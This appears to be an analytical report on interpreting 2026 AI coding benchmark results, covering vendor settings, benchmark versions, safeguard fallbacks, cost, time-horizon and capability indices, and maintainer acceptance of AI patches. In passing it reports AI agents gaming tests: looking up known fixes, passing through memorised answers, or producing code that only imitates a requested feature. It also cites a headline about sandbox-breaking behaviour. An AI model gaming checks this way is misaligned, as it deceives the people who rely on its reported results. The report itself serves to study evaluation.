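Here σ is the standard deviation of each score, and 1.16 is the expected maximum of five draws from a standard normal distribution. Averaging five runs for each setting reduces the excess to about 2 points. A rival that published only one setting does not get this advantage. Choosing the best setting is reasonable if the company then reruns the test with that setting and publishes the new score.

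### Missing tasks and changing versions

OpenAI compared GPT-6.2 Astra with Claude Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work that gives partial credit. Astra scored 5.5 points higher. But according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), Astra's score covered all 122 tasks, while Fable's covered 113 because the leaderboard had excluded nine on which another model answered in Fable's place. OpenAI also ran Astra at the xhigh setting and used Fable's result at the max setting.

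Engadget reported a score of 59.3% for the earlier GPT-6 Astra on this benchmark, and OpenAI says the new model scored 5.2 points more. If both figures use the same measure, the new Astra scored about 64.5% and Fable about 59.0%. Giving Fable zero on the nine missing tasks would lower its score to 54.6%, and giving it full marks would raise it to 62.0%. Astra would still lead by between 2.5 and 9.9 points, so the exclusion doesn't reverse the result, though it could change the size of the lead considerably.

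Epoch AI's SWE-bench Verified scores leave out the 16 tasks that don't run reliably on its machines. A model that scores 80% on the other 484 could score from 77.4% to 80.6% on the full set, depending on how many of the 16 it would solve. Epoch AI also upgraded its harness in February 2026, so differences between scores from before and after the upgrade may be partly due to the harness.

The benchmark's version can matter more than any of this. In OpenAI's table, the same model, Fable 5, scored 84.3% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 but 42.0% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, where the tasks had changed.

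A new version of a benchmark isn't always harder. Opus 5 scored 43.5% on Terminal-Bench 3.0 and 52.3% on 4.0, which removed eight of the 74 tasks and set generous time limits. Even if Opus 5 had failed all eight, removing them would have raised its score only to about 49% (about 32 of 66 tasks). The rest of the increase probably came from the new time limits, repairs to the tasks, or differences between the testers.

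Version labels also get lost as figures spread. CodingFleet's *Claude Fable 5 complete review* (2026) gives Fable 5 29.3% on "FrontierCode Diamond", and The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) gives the same number for plain "FrontierCode". A reader who compared that figure with Fable 5.2's 49.1% might be looking at scores on two different sets of tasks.

### Which version of the model took the test?

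Anthropic sells one underlying model as two products. According to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos, which has fewer restrictions. A benchmark score for Mythos therefore describes a product that most customers can't buy.

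When Fable's safeguards block a request, Anthropic passes it to another model, which is called a safeguard fallback. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that for Fable 5.2, Opus 4.8 answers the blocked cybersecurity requests and Opus 5 answers the biology ones. A published Fable score can therefore include work by an older model.

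Ordinary bug fixes rarely seem to trigger the safeguards. Agentpedia's copy of Anthropic's June results lists SWE-bench Pro scores of 80.0% for Fable 5 and 80.3% for Mythos 5. On Terminal-Bench, which includes tasks closer to security work, Fable scored 84.3% and Mythos 88.0%, and 20.9% of Fable's attempts used the fallback model. If the two products did equally well on the other attempts, Fable's pass rate on those that used the fallback was about 18 points lower than Mythos's.

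Confusing Fable with Mythos can exaggerate a model's lead. CodingFleet's copy of the table gives Fable 5 Mythos's score of 88.0%, which puts it 4.6 points ahead of GPT-5.5, at 83.4%. Fable's own score was only 0.9 points ahead. Anthropic has mixed up the names too. Two days after it published the June *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (2026), it changed "Mythos" to "Fable" on figures in three sections. The confusion continued in November, when Mowshowitz credited the 74.6% on Terminal-Bench-Science to Fable 5.2 and Hindustan Times credited it to Mythos 5.2.

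The testing company Vals AI measured the effect of fallback on Fable 5.1. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports a score of 85.02% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 with fallback, and 79.03% if each attempt that used fallback counts as a failure. Fallback occurred in 23 of 267 attempts. The two percentages correspond to 227 and 211 passes, so the fallback models must have passed 16 of the 23. An evaluator can handle those attempts in three ways:

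| Treatment of the 23 attempts | Passes | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Accept the fallback model's answers | 227 of 267 | 85.0% |
| Count them as failures | 211 of 267 | 79.0% |
| Leave them out | 211 of 244 | 86.5% |

Leaving out blocked requests produces the highest of the three scores, and the leaderboard did this for Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam. For somebody choosing a product, the right score depends on whether their software will use the fallback. If it won't, a blocked request is a failure. None of the three scores measures what the model could do without safeguards, which is what matters for risk assessment.

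Fallback probably affects Fable 5.2 less than Fable 5.1. In early testing, Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocks with Fable 5.2, including about 60% fewer for cybersecurity. Those figures come from people using its products, though, and benchmark tasks may trigger blocks at a different rate.

Companies sometimes turn safeguards off for a test. For example, Anthropic compared Mythos 5.2 with "Opus 5.5 with safeguards disabled" at rediscovering known security flaws. This is a sensible way to compare abilities, but customers normally use Opus 5.5 with its safeguards on.

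An outside tester may also receive a version that is never released. According to Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), METR evaluated an early version of the model behind Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 that was stronger at AI research and development than the one Anthropic released. So even a pre-release report by an independent group needs to specify which version it tested.

### Vendor runs and independent runs

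Developers know which prompts, tools and settings suit their models, so their own scores are often the best evidence of what a model can do when used well. They also have access before anyone else. When DeepLearning.AI's *Behold Mythos!* (2026) covered the June launch of Mythos 5, no independent evaluations were available because outsiders could not simply buy access to the model. Developers can give others early access, as Anthropic did with Mercor, but they choose who gets it.

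An independent evaluator can apply the same rules to every model and has less reason to prefer a particular winner. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Artificial Analysis scored both Opus 5.5 and Astra at 59.6%, which was 6.8 points below Anthropic's figure for Opus 5.5 and 1.7 points above its figure for Astra. The public leaderboard was closer to Anthropic's figures, so Artificial Analysis may have elicited less from Opus 5.5. The difference doesn't necessarily mean that Anthropic did anything improper, because a company's table will tend to favour its own model if it tunes that model carefully and copies other models' scores or runs those models untuned.

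The GPT-6.2 launch produced a clearer disagreement. OpenAI said its new models were better at making and testing complex changes in existing code, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026). But Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) found no improvement on its Coding Agent Index, where GPT-6.2 Astra matched GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol scored 3 points lower than GPT-6.1 Sol. Artificial Analysis ran the models in OpenAI's own Codex harness at maximum effort, so an unfamiliar harness can't explain this.

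The index also measures more than writing code. Artificial Analysis traced Sol's decline to SWE-Atlas-QnA, the set of technical questions, where its score dropped 14 points because it more often left out key facts. The index has three equally weighted components, so that drop alone would lower it by 4.7 points. It fell by only 3, so Sol's scores on the other two components must have risen by a combined total of roughly 5 points. OpenAI's claim about Sol's coding could therefore be right even though Sol's index score fell. The same argument can't be made for Astra without its component scores.

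Independent evaluators also make choices that affect scores. Artificial Analysis, for instance, ranked Fable 5 using max effort, with Opus 4.8 as the fallback for blocked requests, and a different rule for those requests would have produced a different score. Scores can also differ between versions of an index. GPT-6 Astra scored 61.2 on version 4.1.1 of the Intelligence Index, Artificial Analysis's broader ranking, and about 57 on version 5.0.1. Evaluators can also be only partly independent, since Artificial Analysis has worked with Google DeepMind to launch one of that company's benchmarks.

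The most useful evidence for a buyer is an independent run with the harness and setting they plan to use. The developer's score is often better evidence of the most a model can do, provided outsiders can repeat it. A large gap between the two scores is a reason to look for the setting that caused it before trusting either.

### What a solved task costs

Two models with the same pass rate can differ greatly in price, so some evaluators now report cost next to the score. A simple way to combine the two is

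cost per solved task = average cost per attempt / pass rate

On FrontierCode, Fable 5.2 cost $14.19 per task at xhigh and $44.70 at max. Its pass rates were 49.1% and 45.7%, so each solved task cost about $29 at xhigh and $98 at max. Aleinikov notes that Anthropic advises users to start testing Fable at high effort, not max. Because GPT-6.2 Sol nearly matched GPT-6.2 Astra on FrontierCode 2.0, its cost per solved task is also about a fifth of Astra's.

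Cost comparisons depend on settings as much as score comparisons do. OpenAI says Astra beat Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam at about 5% of the cost per task. Both models list at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, and Fable's price for re-reading cached tokens is lower, so the 20-fold difference must come almost entirely from how many tokens each model used. OpenAI compared Astra at xhigh with Fable at max, and on FrontierCode Fable cost 68% less at xhigh than at max. If the same were true on Agents' Last Exam, Astra's cost would be about 16% of Fable's. That is still a big saving, but the difference would be about sixfold instead of 20-fold.

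Artificial Analysis plots many settings instead of choosing one, and marks the Pareto frontier, the set of options that no other option beats on both cost and score. An option off the frontier is a poor choice on that benchmark, because another option scores at least as high and costs no more. Most of the places on the Intelligence Index frontier belong to OpenAI's models, and some belong to models from Anthropic and Meta. GPT-6.2 Astra scores 62 at $4.00 per task, and GPT-6.2 Sol scores 57 at $1.01. Fable 5.2 is also on the frontier, scoring 62 at high effort and 65 at max. Several effort levels of Astra and Sol are on the Coding Agent Index frontier, even though neither model improved its score there.

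The model with the lowest cost per solved task can still be the more expensive choice, because somebody has to find and fix its failures. Suppose model A costs $15 more per task than model B and solves 5 percentage points more tasks. A is the better choice only if each failure costs more than $300 ($15 / 0.05) in engineer time and other losses. On routine work with good tests, a failure may cost very little, which makes B the better choice. On a large migration, where a bad change can go unnoticed for days, a failure can easily cost more than $300.

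## What does a rise from one model generation to the next show?

When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it reported a score of 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, up from 37.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Next Web. Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* (2026) compares the same two models on an older version of the benchmark, where Astra scored 87.27% and Sol 85.77%. The gain between generations was about 21 points or 1.5 points, depending on the version. Both figures can be correct because a percentage point doesn't represent a fixed amount of ability across versions.

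### Why ten points are not always worth the same

A rise from 40% to 50% removes a sixth of a model's failures, and a rise from 80% to 90% removes half. In either case, someone who gives the model 100 similar tasks has ten fewer failures to fix. But the second rise usually takes a larger improvement in the model, because the tasks still unsolved at 80% tend to be the hard ones.

Odds, the number of successes per failure, are another way to compare rises. A score of 80% means odds of 4, and a score of 90% means odds of 9.

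| Rise in score | Points gained | Share of failures removed | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% to 50% | 10 | 17% | 1.5 |
| 80% to 90% | 10 | 50% | 2.25 |
| 23.3% to 80.3% (best scores on SWE-bench Pro) | 57 | 74% | 13 |
| 80.9% to 95.0% (best scores on SWE-bench Verified) | 14.1 | 74% | 4.5 |

The score rose by four times as many points on SWE-bench Pro as on SWE-bench Verified, but both rises eliminated the same share of failures. The scores alone don't show which rise was the bigger advance, because that depends on how hard the newly solved tasks were.

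On a benchmark with 30 easy tasks, 60 of middling difficulty and 10 very hard ones, a model that can almost do the middling tasks would score 30%. A slightly better model would score 90%, and a much better one might still score 90%. *A benchmark is a sensor*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes the trade-off for someone writing 1,000 questions. If the questions are all about equally hard, the benchmark measures very precisely, but only for models near that level. Varying the difficulty widely covers more models but leaves few questions at any one level, which makes the results noisier.

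SWE-bench Verified tasks cover a fairly narrow range of difficulty. OpenAI's reviewers estimated that a developer would need no more than an hour for 455 of the 500 tasks. Scores on such a benchmark climb quickly once models can handle the typical task, then flatten.

### SWE-bench from 2% to saturation

In 2023, Claude 2 solved 1.96% of the original SWE-bench tasks using files retrieved by a simple text search. Less than three years later, the best score on the Verified set was 95.0%.

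| Date | Model | Task set | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Claude 2 | Original | 1.96% |
| 2024 | GPT-4o | Original | 16% |
| 2024 | GPT-4o | Verified | 33.2% |
| August 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1 | Verified | 74.5% |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Verified | 80.9% |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Verified | 95.0% |

The two figures from late 2025 and earlier are the developers' own, as quoted in Buntz's *Claude Opus 4.1 boosts AI coding and research with 64K context* (2025) and *How GPT-5.2 stacks up against Gemini 3.0 and Claude Opus 4.5* (2025). The June figure comes from a leaderboard copied by the agency Digital Applied (2026), which reports that Vals AI obtained the same score.

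GPT-4o appears twice in the table because its score doubled when OpenAI switched to the screened tasks. On a chart that runs from 1.96% to 95.0%, that switch looks like model progress. Changing the harness can have a similar effect. Scores rose significantly when Epoch AI upgraded its harness in February 2026, and its default chart now leaves out all earlier results.

By December 2025 the benchmark was close to saturation, where the best models score so high that a benchmark no longer separates them. Opus 4.5 scored 80.9% and GPT-5.2 scored 80.0%, a difference of four or five tasks.

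Scores then rose well past 83.6%, the rough ceiling implied by OpenAI's first audit. Fable 5 scored 95.0%, or 475 tasks, so even if it solved all 418 tasks in which the audit found no flaw, it must also have passed at least 57 of the 82 it judged flawed. As with SWE-bench Pro, those passes could come from reviewers' mistakes, lucky guesses or memorised answers, so the final 14 points are much weaker evidence of better programming than the climb from 33% to 75%.

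SWE-bench Pro went through the same cycle faster. OpenAI reported that the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, or from about 170 solved tasks to 587. The starting point exaggerates the improvement. Deng and colleagues put GPT-5, which came out in August 2025, before the eight months began, at 41.8% on the same tasks, so a third of the 57-point rise was probably available from an existing model with a better setup.

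The later scores have problems too. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken, and some agents looked up the fixes. On the related SWE-bench Multilingual, Cursor found that sealing the test environment removed about 60% of the gain from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.8. Still, Opus 4.8 solved 73.0% of the SWE-bench Pro tasks in Cursor's sealed setup, 31 percentage points more than GPT-5 did in 2025. The setups differ, and sealing doesn't stop a model from using memorised answers, but a large part of the rise looks real.

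Repairing the benchmark didn't restore its usefulness for comparing generations. Claude Opus 5 scored 99.4% on the 642 tasks in Scale AI's repaired version, failing about four, so a better model could barely improve on that score.

### How new versions of Terminal-Bench moved the scores

Terminal-Bench's maintainers have repaired it, replaced its tasks and removed the ones that became too easy. Each kind of change affects scores differently.

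Terminal-Bench 2.1, from May 2026, kept the 89 tasks of version 2.0 and repaired 28 of them. The Terminal-Bench team (2026) found that outside software had changed since nine of the tasks were created. Another eight had limits on memory, processing power or time that were too tight for a valid solution to finish reliably. In the rest, the instructions didn't match the tests. For example, one task asked for a PostgreSQL query, but the tests checked for the output of a different system, Spark SQL.

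Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* gives scores for 14 combinations of model and harness on both versions of the benchmark. The repairs changed these scores by between −0.9 and +12.1 points, with an average gain of 4.8. Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code gained the most, going from 58.0% to 70.1%. Its successor, Opus 4.7, scored 68.9% on version 2.1 in the same harness, about a point lower. Comparing that score with Opus 4.6's old 58.0% would instead show a gain of almost 11 points.

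The Terminal-Bench team replaced all the tasks for version 3.0 because many of the older ones had saturated and the leading entries had similar scores. The scores below come from the Terminal-Bench team and Snorkel AI, and every model ran in its developer's own harness.

| Model | Version 2.1 | Version 3.0 | Version 4.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 87.4% | – | 58.2% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 83.8% | 33.8% | 44.5% |
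| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.9% | 21.1% | 23.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 78.4% | 20.8% | 21.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 75.7% | 14.3% | 17.3% |

Astra's score is 29 points lower on version 4.0 because the tasks are harder. The harder tasks also widen the gaps between models. Fable 5 leads Opus 4.8 by 4.9 points on version 2.1, 12.7 on version 3.0 and 20.9 on version 4.0. The gap also grows when the scores are converted to odds, with Fable 5's odds of success 1.4, 1.9 and 2.6 times those of Opus 4.8. The size of a generational gain therefore depends on the tasks, whether it is measured in points or odds.

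Terminal-Bench 4.0 dropped eight of the version 3.0 tasks. According to the release notes, two were saturated, two triggered refusals from models, two had publicly available solutions, and two had unresolved quality or compatibility problems. The maintainers count a task as saturated when every model in the latest generation of every family solves it in all five attempts.

Removing saturated tasks, which every model solves, lowers models' scores. A model that solves 40 of 68 tasks, or 58.8%, drops to 38 of 66, or 57.6%, when two such tasks are removed. A benchmark that keeps dropping solved tasks and adding harder ones could have the same top score for years while models improved. Its scores can show progress only if the old and new models are tested on the same version.

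When the first digit of the benchmark's version number changes, evaluators must rerun the models. When the second changes, they can regrade the saved work with corrected tests, and when the third changes, old scores remain valid. Rerunning models is expensive. On Snorkel AI's version 4.0 leaderboard, the 22 entries with a listed cost total about $80,000.

Under this rule, version 4.1 should differ from 4.0 only in its grading, and the scores support that. Opus 5.5 scores 65.8% on version 4.1 and 64.8% on 4.0. Fable 5.2 also scores 65.8% on 4.1, and Snorkel AI lists both models behind Copilot Fusion, at 71.2%. On FrontierSWE v2, however, Fable 5.2 leads Opus 5.5 by 7.6 points, so the gain from Anthropic's September model to its November one depends on the benchmark.

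Scores can still rise a lot on a single version of the benchmark. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) reports that GPT-6.1 Terra, a cheaper OpenAI model, solved 50.3% of the version 4.0 tasks in October. GPT-5.6 Terra, released in June, solved 21.5%, or 19 fewer tasks. GPT-6.1 Terra also scored 13 points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol, a June model that is stronger and more expensive than GPT-5.6 Terra.

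Composite rankings change in the same way. TRT Haber's *Yapay zekada liderlik yarışı*, a Turkish news report, follows Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index through two updates in one week in September. At the start, Fable 5.1 led Astra 66 to 61. Four days later, after Artificial Analysis added new tests and dropped a saturated science test, the lead was 57 to 55. Three days after that, when it had added two more tests, including Terminal-Bench, both models scored 53, though neither model had changed.

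### Epoch's index

Epoch AI estimates that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, so no single one covers many generations. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) links them by estimating the ability of each model and the difficulty of each benchmark together. The method comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

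expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a is the benchmark's slope, which determines how quickly scores rise with ability. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

The same gain in ability can raise scores by different amounts on two equally difficult benchmarks if their slopes differ. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, both have an estimated difficulty of 145.4, but WeirdML's slope is 0.08 and ARC-AGI's is 0.21. A model whose ability rises from 140 to 150 should go from 39% to 59% on WeirdML, a gain of 20 points, and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI, a gain of 47 points.

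To see how the method connects two generations, suppose an old benchmark has a difficulty of 130 and a new one 150, both with a slope of 0.2.

1. An old model scores 73% on the old benchmark. Its odds are 2.7, and the logarithm of 2.7 divided by the slope is about 5, so its ability is 130 + 5 = 135.
2. A new model scores 50% on the new benchmark, so its ability is 150.
3. The gain is 15 points, although neither model has taken the other's test.

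The difficulties come from the scores of models tested on both benchmarks. For example, a model with an ability of 140 should score 88% on the old benchmark and 12% on the new one. In the real data, GPT-4 scored 92% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, but 1% on a harder mathematics contest. GPT-5 scored 87% on the contest and 25% on FrontierMath, which is harder still. Results from the many models in between link the three tests.

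Epoch AI fits all of these numbers at once and publishes a 90% interval for each model. It includes a model only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%, because scores near 0% or 100% give little information about ability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, used a simpler version in which accuracy rises roughly linearly with ability.

The formula assumes that one number can describe a model's ability. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, a post on LessWrong, objects that some tests are trivial for people and hard for models, which a single scale of difficulty can't represent. The post instead estimates four skills for each model. A model can also gain several ECI points by improving at mathematics, so a higher ECI doesn't necessarily mean better coding. Epoch AI publishes a separate software engineering index, but it uses fewer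 benchmarks.

Faults in the scores also affect the index. If training contamination raises a whole generation's results, the increase appears in the index as a gain in ability. Epoch AI warns that developers may optimise for particular benchmarks and publish selected results, and it adds its own runs and independent leaderboards to limit the effect. It says its method still needs better infrastructure for like-for-like comparisons.

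### METR's time horizon

METR measures progress in hours of human work. It collects tasks, most of them in software, and estimates how long skilled people need for each one. It then tests a model on all of them and fits a curve to the results. In a simple form, the curve is

probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's 50% time horizon (the value of t at which it succeeds half the time), and b determines how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer.

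A model with a horizon of 4 hours and b = 1 should solve 80% of one-hour tasks, 50% of four-hour tasks and 20% of sixteen-hour tasks. If its successor has a horizon of 8 hours, the odds of success double at every length, so one-hour tasks go from 80% to 89% and sixteen-hour tasks from 20% to 33%. A 4-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks would take a human, not how long the model works, and the model can still fail shorter tasks.

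The method assumes that tasks that take people longer are also harder for models, and that success falls smoothly with task length. Both assumptions hold only roughly. A long task may consist of easy, repetitive steps, and a short one may require an idea that the model lacks. The horizon also depends on the mix of tasks, and METR's tasks are more clearly defined than most jobs because somebody has to be able to grade them.

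METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives time horizons of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5. In March, METR corrected its modelling, which cut the values for recent models by up to 20%. It reported a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. METR said in May that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. It described its June figures for GPT-5.6 Sol as not robust.

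The limit exists because a suite with few very long tasks saturates like any other benchmark. Suppose a suite has ten tasks of 16 hours, and none longer. With b = 1, a model with a 32-hour horizon should solve about seven of them, and a model with a 64-hour horizon should solve eight. One extra success, which can easily come from luck, would double the estimate.

### Do the two methods agree about the pace?

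Both methods put the recent pace of progress well above the earlier one. In METR's January table, the time horizon doubled about every 196 days since 2019, and every 89 days since 2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) gives a slower recent rate of roughly one doubling every four months.

On Epoch AI's scale, GPT-4 scored 126 in March 2023, o1 scored 142 in December 2024, GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026. Scores rose by about 9 points a year from GPT-4 to o1 and about 16 points a year from GPT-5 to Astra. Epoch AI's trend line from September 2026 shows a rise of 14 points a year over the previous two years.

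According to Epoch AI, a gain of 5 points on its index corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's horizon when the index launched. At that rate, a pace of 14 to 16 points a year would mean a doubling about every four months, which matches Anthropic's estimate and is slower than METR's 89 days. This is only a partial check, since the 5-point rule itself comes from comparing the two series. The new information is that the index has kept up its pace since its launch.

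The rule also gives an estimate of how far the newest models may be beyond METR's range. Astra is 17 points above GPT-5, which corresponds to 3.4 doublings. Starting from GPT-5's 214 minutes, that gives a horizon of about 38 hours, or about 30 if the March correction lowered GPT-5's figure by a full 20%. METR's tasks can't confirm or refute such an estimate, so the comparison for 2026 rests mostly on Epoch AI's index, which points to fast and fairly steady progress with no clear sign of further acceleration.

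## Does a higher score mean more useful software work?

Maintainers can reject a patch that passes every test, because they also want readable code that follows the project's conventions and leaves unrelated parts alone. SWE-bench's tests check none of those things. The most direct measurement of how much this matters is a study METR published in March 2026, in which maintainers said whether they would accept patches written by AI agents.

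### Would a maintainer accept the patch?

METR recruited four active maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified: two from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest, a tool for testing Python code. They reviewed 296 AI-written patches for 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. The patches came from agents using five models, from an early version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in late 2025. METR mixed in 47 of the original human patches and did not tell the reviewers who had written each patch.

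The maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub and either accepted each one or requested changes, as they would for a real contribution, with two exceptions. They could not run the project's usual automatic checks, so METR told them that the patches had passed an automated grader. METR also asked them to ignore missing tests, since nobody had told the agents to write any. Ignoring missing tests favoured the agents, because a real maintainer might have sent back a patch without them. METR counted any patch that failed the benchmark's own tests as rejected.

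Maintainers accepted only 68% of the 47 human patches, even though the projects had already merged all of them. Opinions differ and standards change, so even a good patch had roughly a one in three chance of rejection in this setting. METR adjusted for this by dividing each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. If maintainers accept a model's patches on 34% of tasks, the adjusted rate is 34 / 68, or 50%. Automated scores need no adjustment because the human patches all pass the benchmark's tests.

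On average, the acceptance rate was 34.9 points below the automated score before the adjustment and 24.2 points below it afterwards, with a standard error of 2.7 points. Together, the two gaps imply these averages:

| Measure | Share of tasks |
|---|---|
| Patch passed the benchmark's tests | about 58% |
| Patch passed, and a maintainer accepted it | about 23% |
| Acceptance after dividing by 0.68 | about 33% |

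The maintainers would have accepted a fix on about a third of tasks, even after the correction for their own strictness. A reader who saw only the automated score of 58% would therefore overestimate how often the fixes were usable.

METR's margin leaves out the uncertainty added by the correction. With 47 human patches, the 95% interval for the 68% runs from about 55% to 81%, which gives gaps of 16 and 30 points. Reviewers may also have recognised some of the human patches, because those patches are now part of the projects. If that raised the 68%, the true gap is smaller than 24 points. But a gap appeared in all three projects, at 18.3 points for scikit-learn, 23.3 for Sphinx and 43.1 for pytest, so its existence is much more certain than its size.

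### Why maintainers rejected patches that passed

Reviewers gave a main reason for each rejection. "Code quality" means the code was verbose or ignored the project's standards. "Breaks other code" means the patch damaged other parts of the project. "Core functionality" means the patch had bugs or did not resolve the issue at all, even though it passed the tests, which suggests that the tests were too weak.

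The mix of reasons for rejecting patches varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had many more patches accepted than 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also rejected more of its passing patches for core functionality failures. Claude Opus 4 had almost no more patches accepted than 3.7 Sonnet, but on many tasks that 3.7 Sonnet had failed outright, it produced patches that passed the tests and fell short only on code quality. Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly on code quality. GPT-5 was much weaker on quality than the Anthropic models.

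Some of these rejections are matters of taste, as Simon Ritter, an executive at the Java company Azul, argues in LeadDev's *AI-generated code passes far more automated tests than human* (2026). The 32% rejection rate for human patches supports him. But METR also asked reviewers to estimate each patch's progress towards an acceptable one, from 0% to 100%. If every passing patch rated above 80% counts as a success, the unadjusted gap shrinks from 34.9 points to 23.8, so about a third of the gap came from near misses. The rest came from patches that reviewers thought needed more than minor changes, and 85% of the human patches counted as successes by the same standard.

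### Is the gap growing?

METR also found weak evidence that maintainer acceptance rose more slowly than the automated score. It estimated the difference at 9.6 points a year, with a standard error of 5.5, so the 95% interval includes zero. When METR kept only the models that had been the best available at release, the difference fell to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1. In scikit-learn, the trend was in the opposite direction. If acceptance does rise more slowly than the score, each new point on the benchmark would be worth less than the last.

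METR acknowledges other limits to the study. It covers one benchmark and one harness, and its newest model is more than a year old. Each agent had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor normally revises a patch after review. METR therefore does not claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. Better prompting might have resolved many of the complaints about style and standards.

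### Grading for quality as well as correctness

Cognition's FrontierCode, first released in June 2026, tries to build the maintainer's judgement into the grading. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing FrontierCode*, describe how maintainers of 36 open-source projects wrote the tasks and the criteria, spending more than 40 hours on each task. The grader combines several kinds of check:

| What the grader checks | How it does so |
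|---|---|
| The change works | Runs hidden tests. On open-ended tasks, a language model first adapts the tests to details such as the function names the agent chose |
| Nothing else breaks, and the code is tidy | Runs the project's build, formatting and style commands |
| The agent's own tests are useful | Runs them on the original faulty code, where they must fail |
| The change stays within its scope | Limits which files, and how many lines, the agent may change |
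| The code is well written | A language model compares it with the maintainer's written criteria |

The maintainer marks each criterion as a blocker if failing it would stop a merge, and as a non-blocker otherwise. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero. In its runs of version 2.0, Artificial Analysis scores a patch that clears every blocker at 70% to 100%, depending on the non-blockers. An overall score of 49% therefore means that between 49% and 70% of attempts cleared every blocker, so it is not a pass rate.

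One task shows how strict a blocker can be. It asks for a new function to handle all warning printing in jsonschema, a C++ project. For warnings that span several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line and the old method for the rest. The printed output is identical, but the patch fails because a later change to where the new function sends its text would split those warnings between two places.

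A careful reviewer might well object to that patch, but the task description didn't explicitly state the requirement, and OpenAI's audits treated unstated requirements in SWE-bench as faults. Cognition argues that the agent has the same context as a human contributor and should work out what the maintainer wants. To keep the criteria fair, each task's author also has to write a valid solution that differs from the reference, and loosen the grading if that solution fails. The author still has to judge which unstated requirements are fair, so a FrontierCode score partly measures how well a model guesses maintainers' preferences.

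In June, Opus 4.8 scored highest, with 51.8% on all 150 tasks, 34.3% on the hardest 100 and 13.4% on the hardest 50. The same model scored 73.0% in Cursor's sealed run of SWE-bench Pro. The difference doesn't measure the share of its working code that maintainers would reject, because Cognition also chose harder tasks.

Cognition sells a coding agent and produced its own evidence that the grading is accurate. It claims 81% fewer grading errors than SWE-bench Pro, but Lu and colleagues describe this figure in one place as covering only wrong solutions accepted and in another as also covering correct solutions rejected. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* takes its scores from Cognition's data and is labelled "Not enough info".

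Ordinary tests also mostly leave out security. *GPT-6 Astra on Codex* (Compagna, 2026) reports separate scores for function and security on real-world coding tasks run by the security company Endor Labs.

| Model and harness | Function | Security |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1, Claude Code | 87.2% | 36.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra, Codex | 82.1% | 34.1% |
| Opus 5, Claude Code | 73.7% | 32.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex | 67.6% | 20.1% |

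Even the best of these agents scored less than half as high on security as on function. Endor Labs has a commercial reason to point this out, but in its figures Astra also scored about 14 points higher than Sol on both measures, so the functional gain did not come with weaker security.

### Meeting most of the requirements

In November 2026, researchers at Alibaba and several Asian universities published a benchmark that shows how much partial and complete success can differ. Arab48, an Arabic-language news site, reports that they started with 37,463 requests developers made to coding agents in 26,314 real sessions. They looked for signs of trouble, such as a user rephrasing a request or undoing the agent's changes by hand, and turned those cases into 273 tasks with 2,331 hidden acceptance criteria. The grading system opens the changed application in a browser and inspects the code. A second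 check looks for solutions that only imitate the requested feature.

| Model | Criteria met, on average | Tasks completed in full |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 69.9% | 26.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.1% | 18.3% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 65.3% | 16.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 62.9% | 15.8% |
| Grok 4.6 | 51.1% | 6.6% |

Tasks have about 8.5 criteria on average. If Astra's failures were spread evenly, with a 69.9% chance of meeting each criterion, it would complete only about 5% of tasks (0.699^8.5). It did everything the user had asked for in 26.4% of tasks, so its failures were concentrated in some of the tasks.

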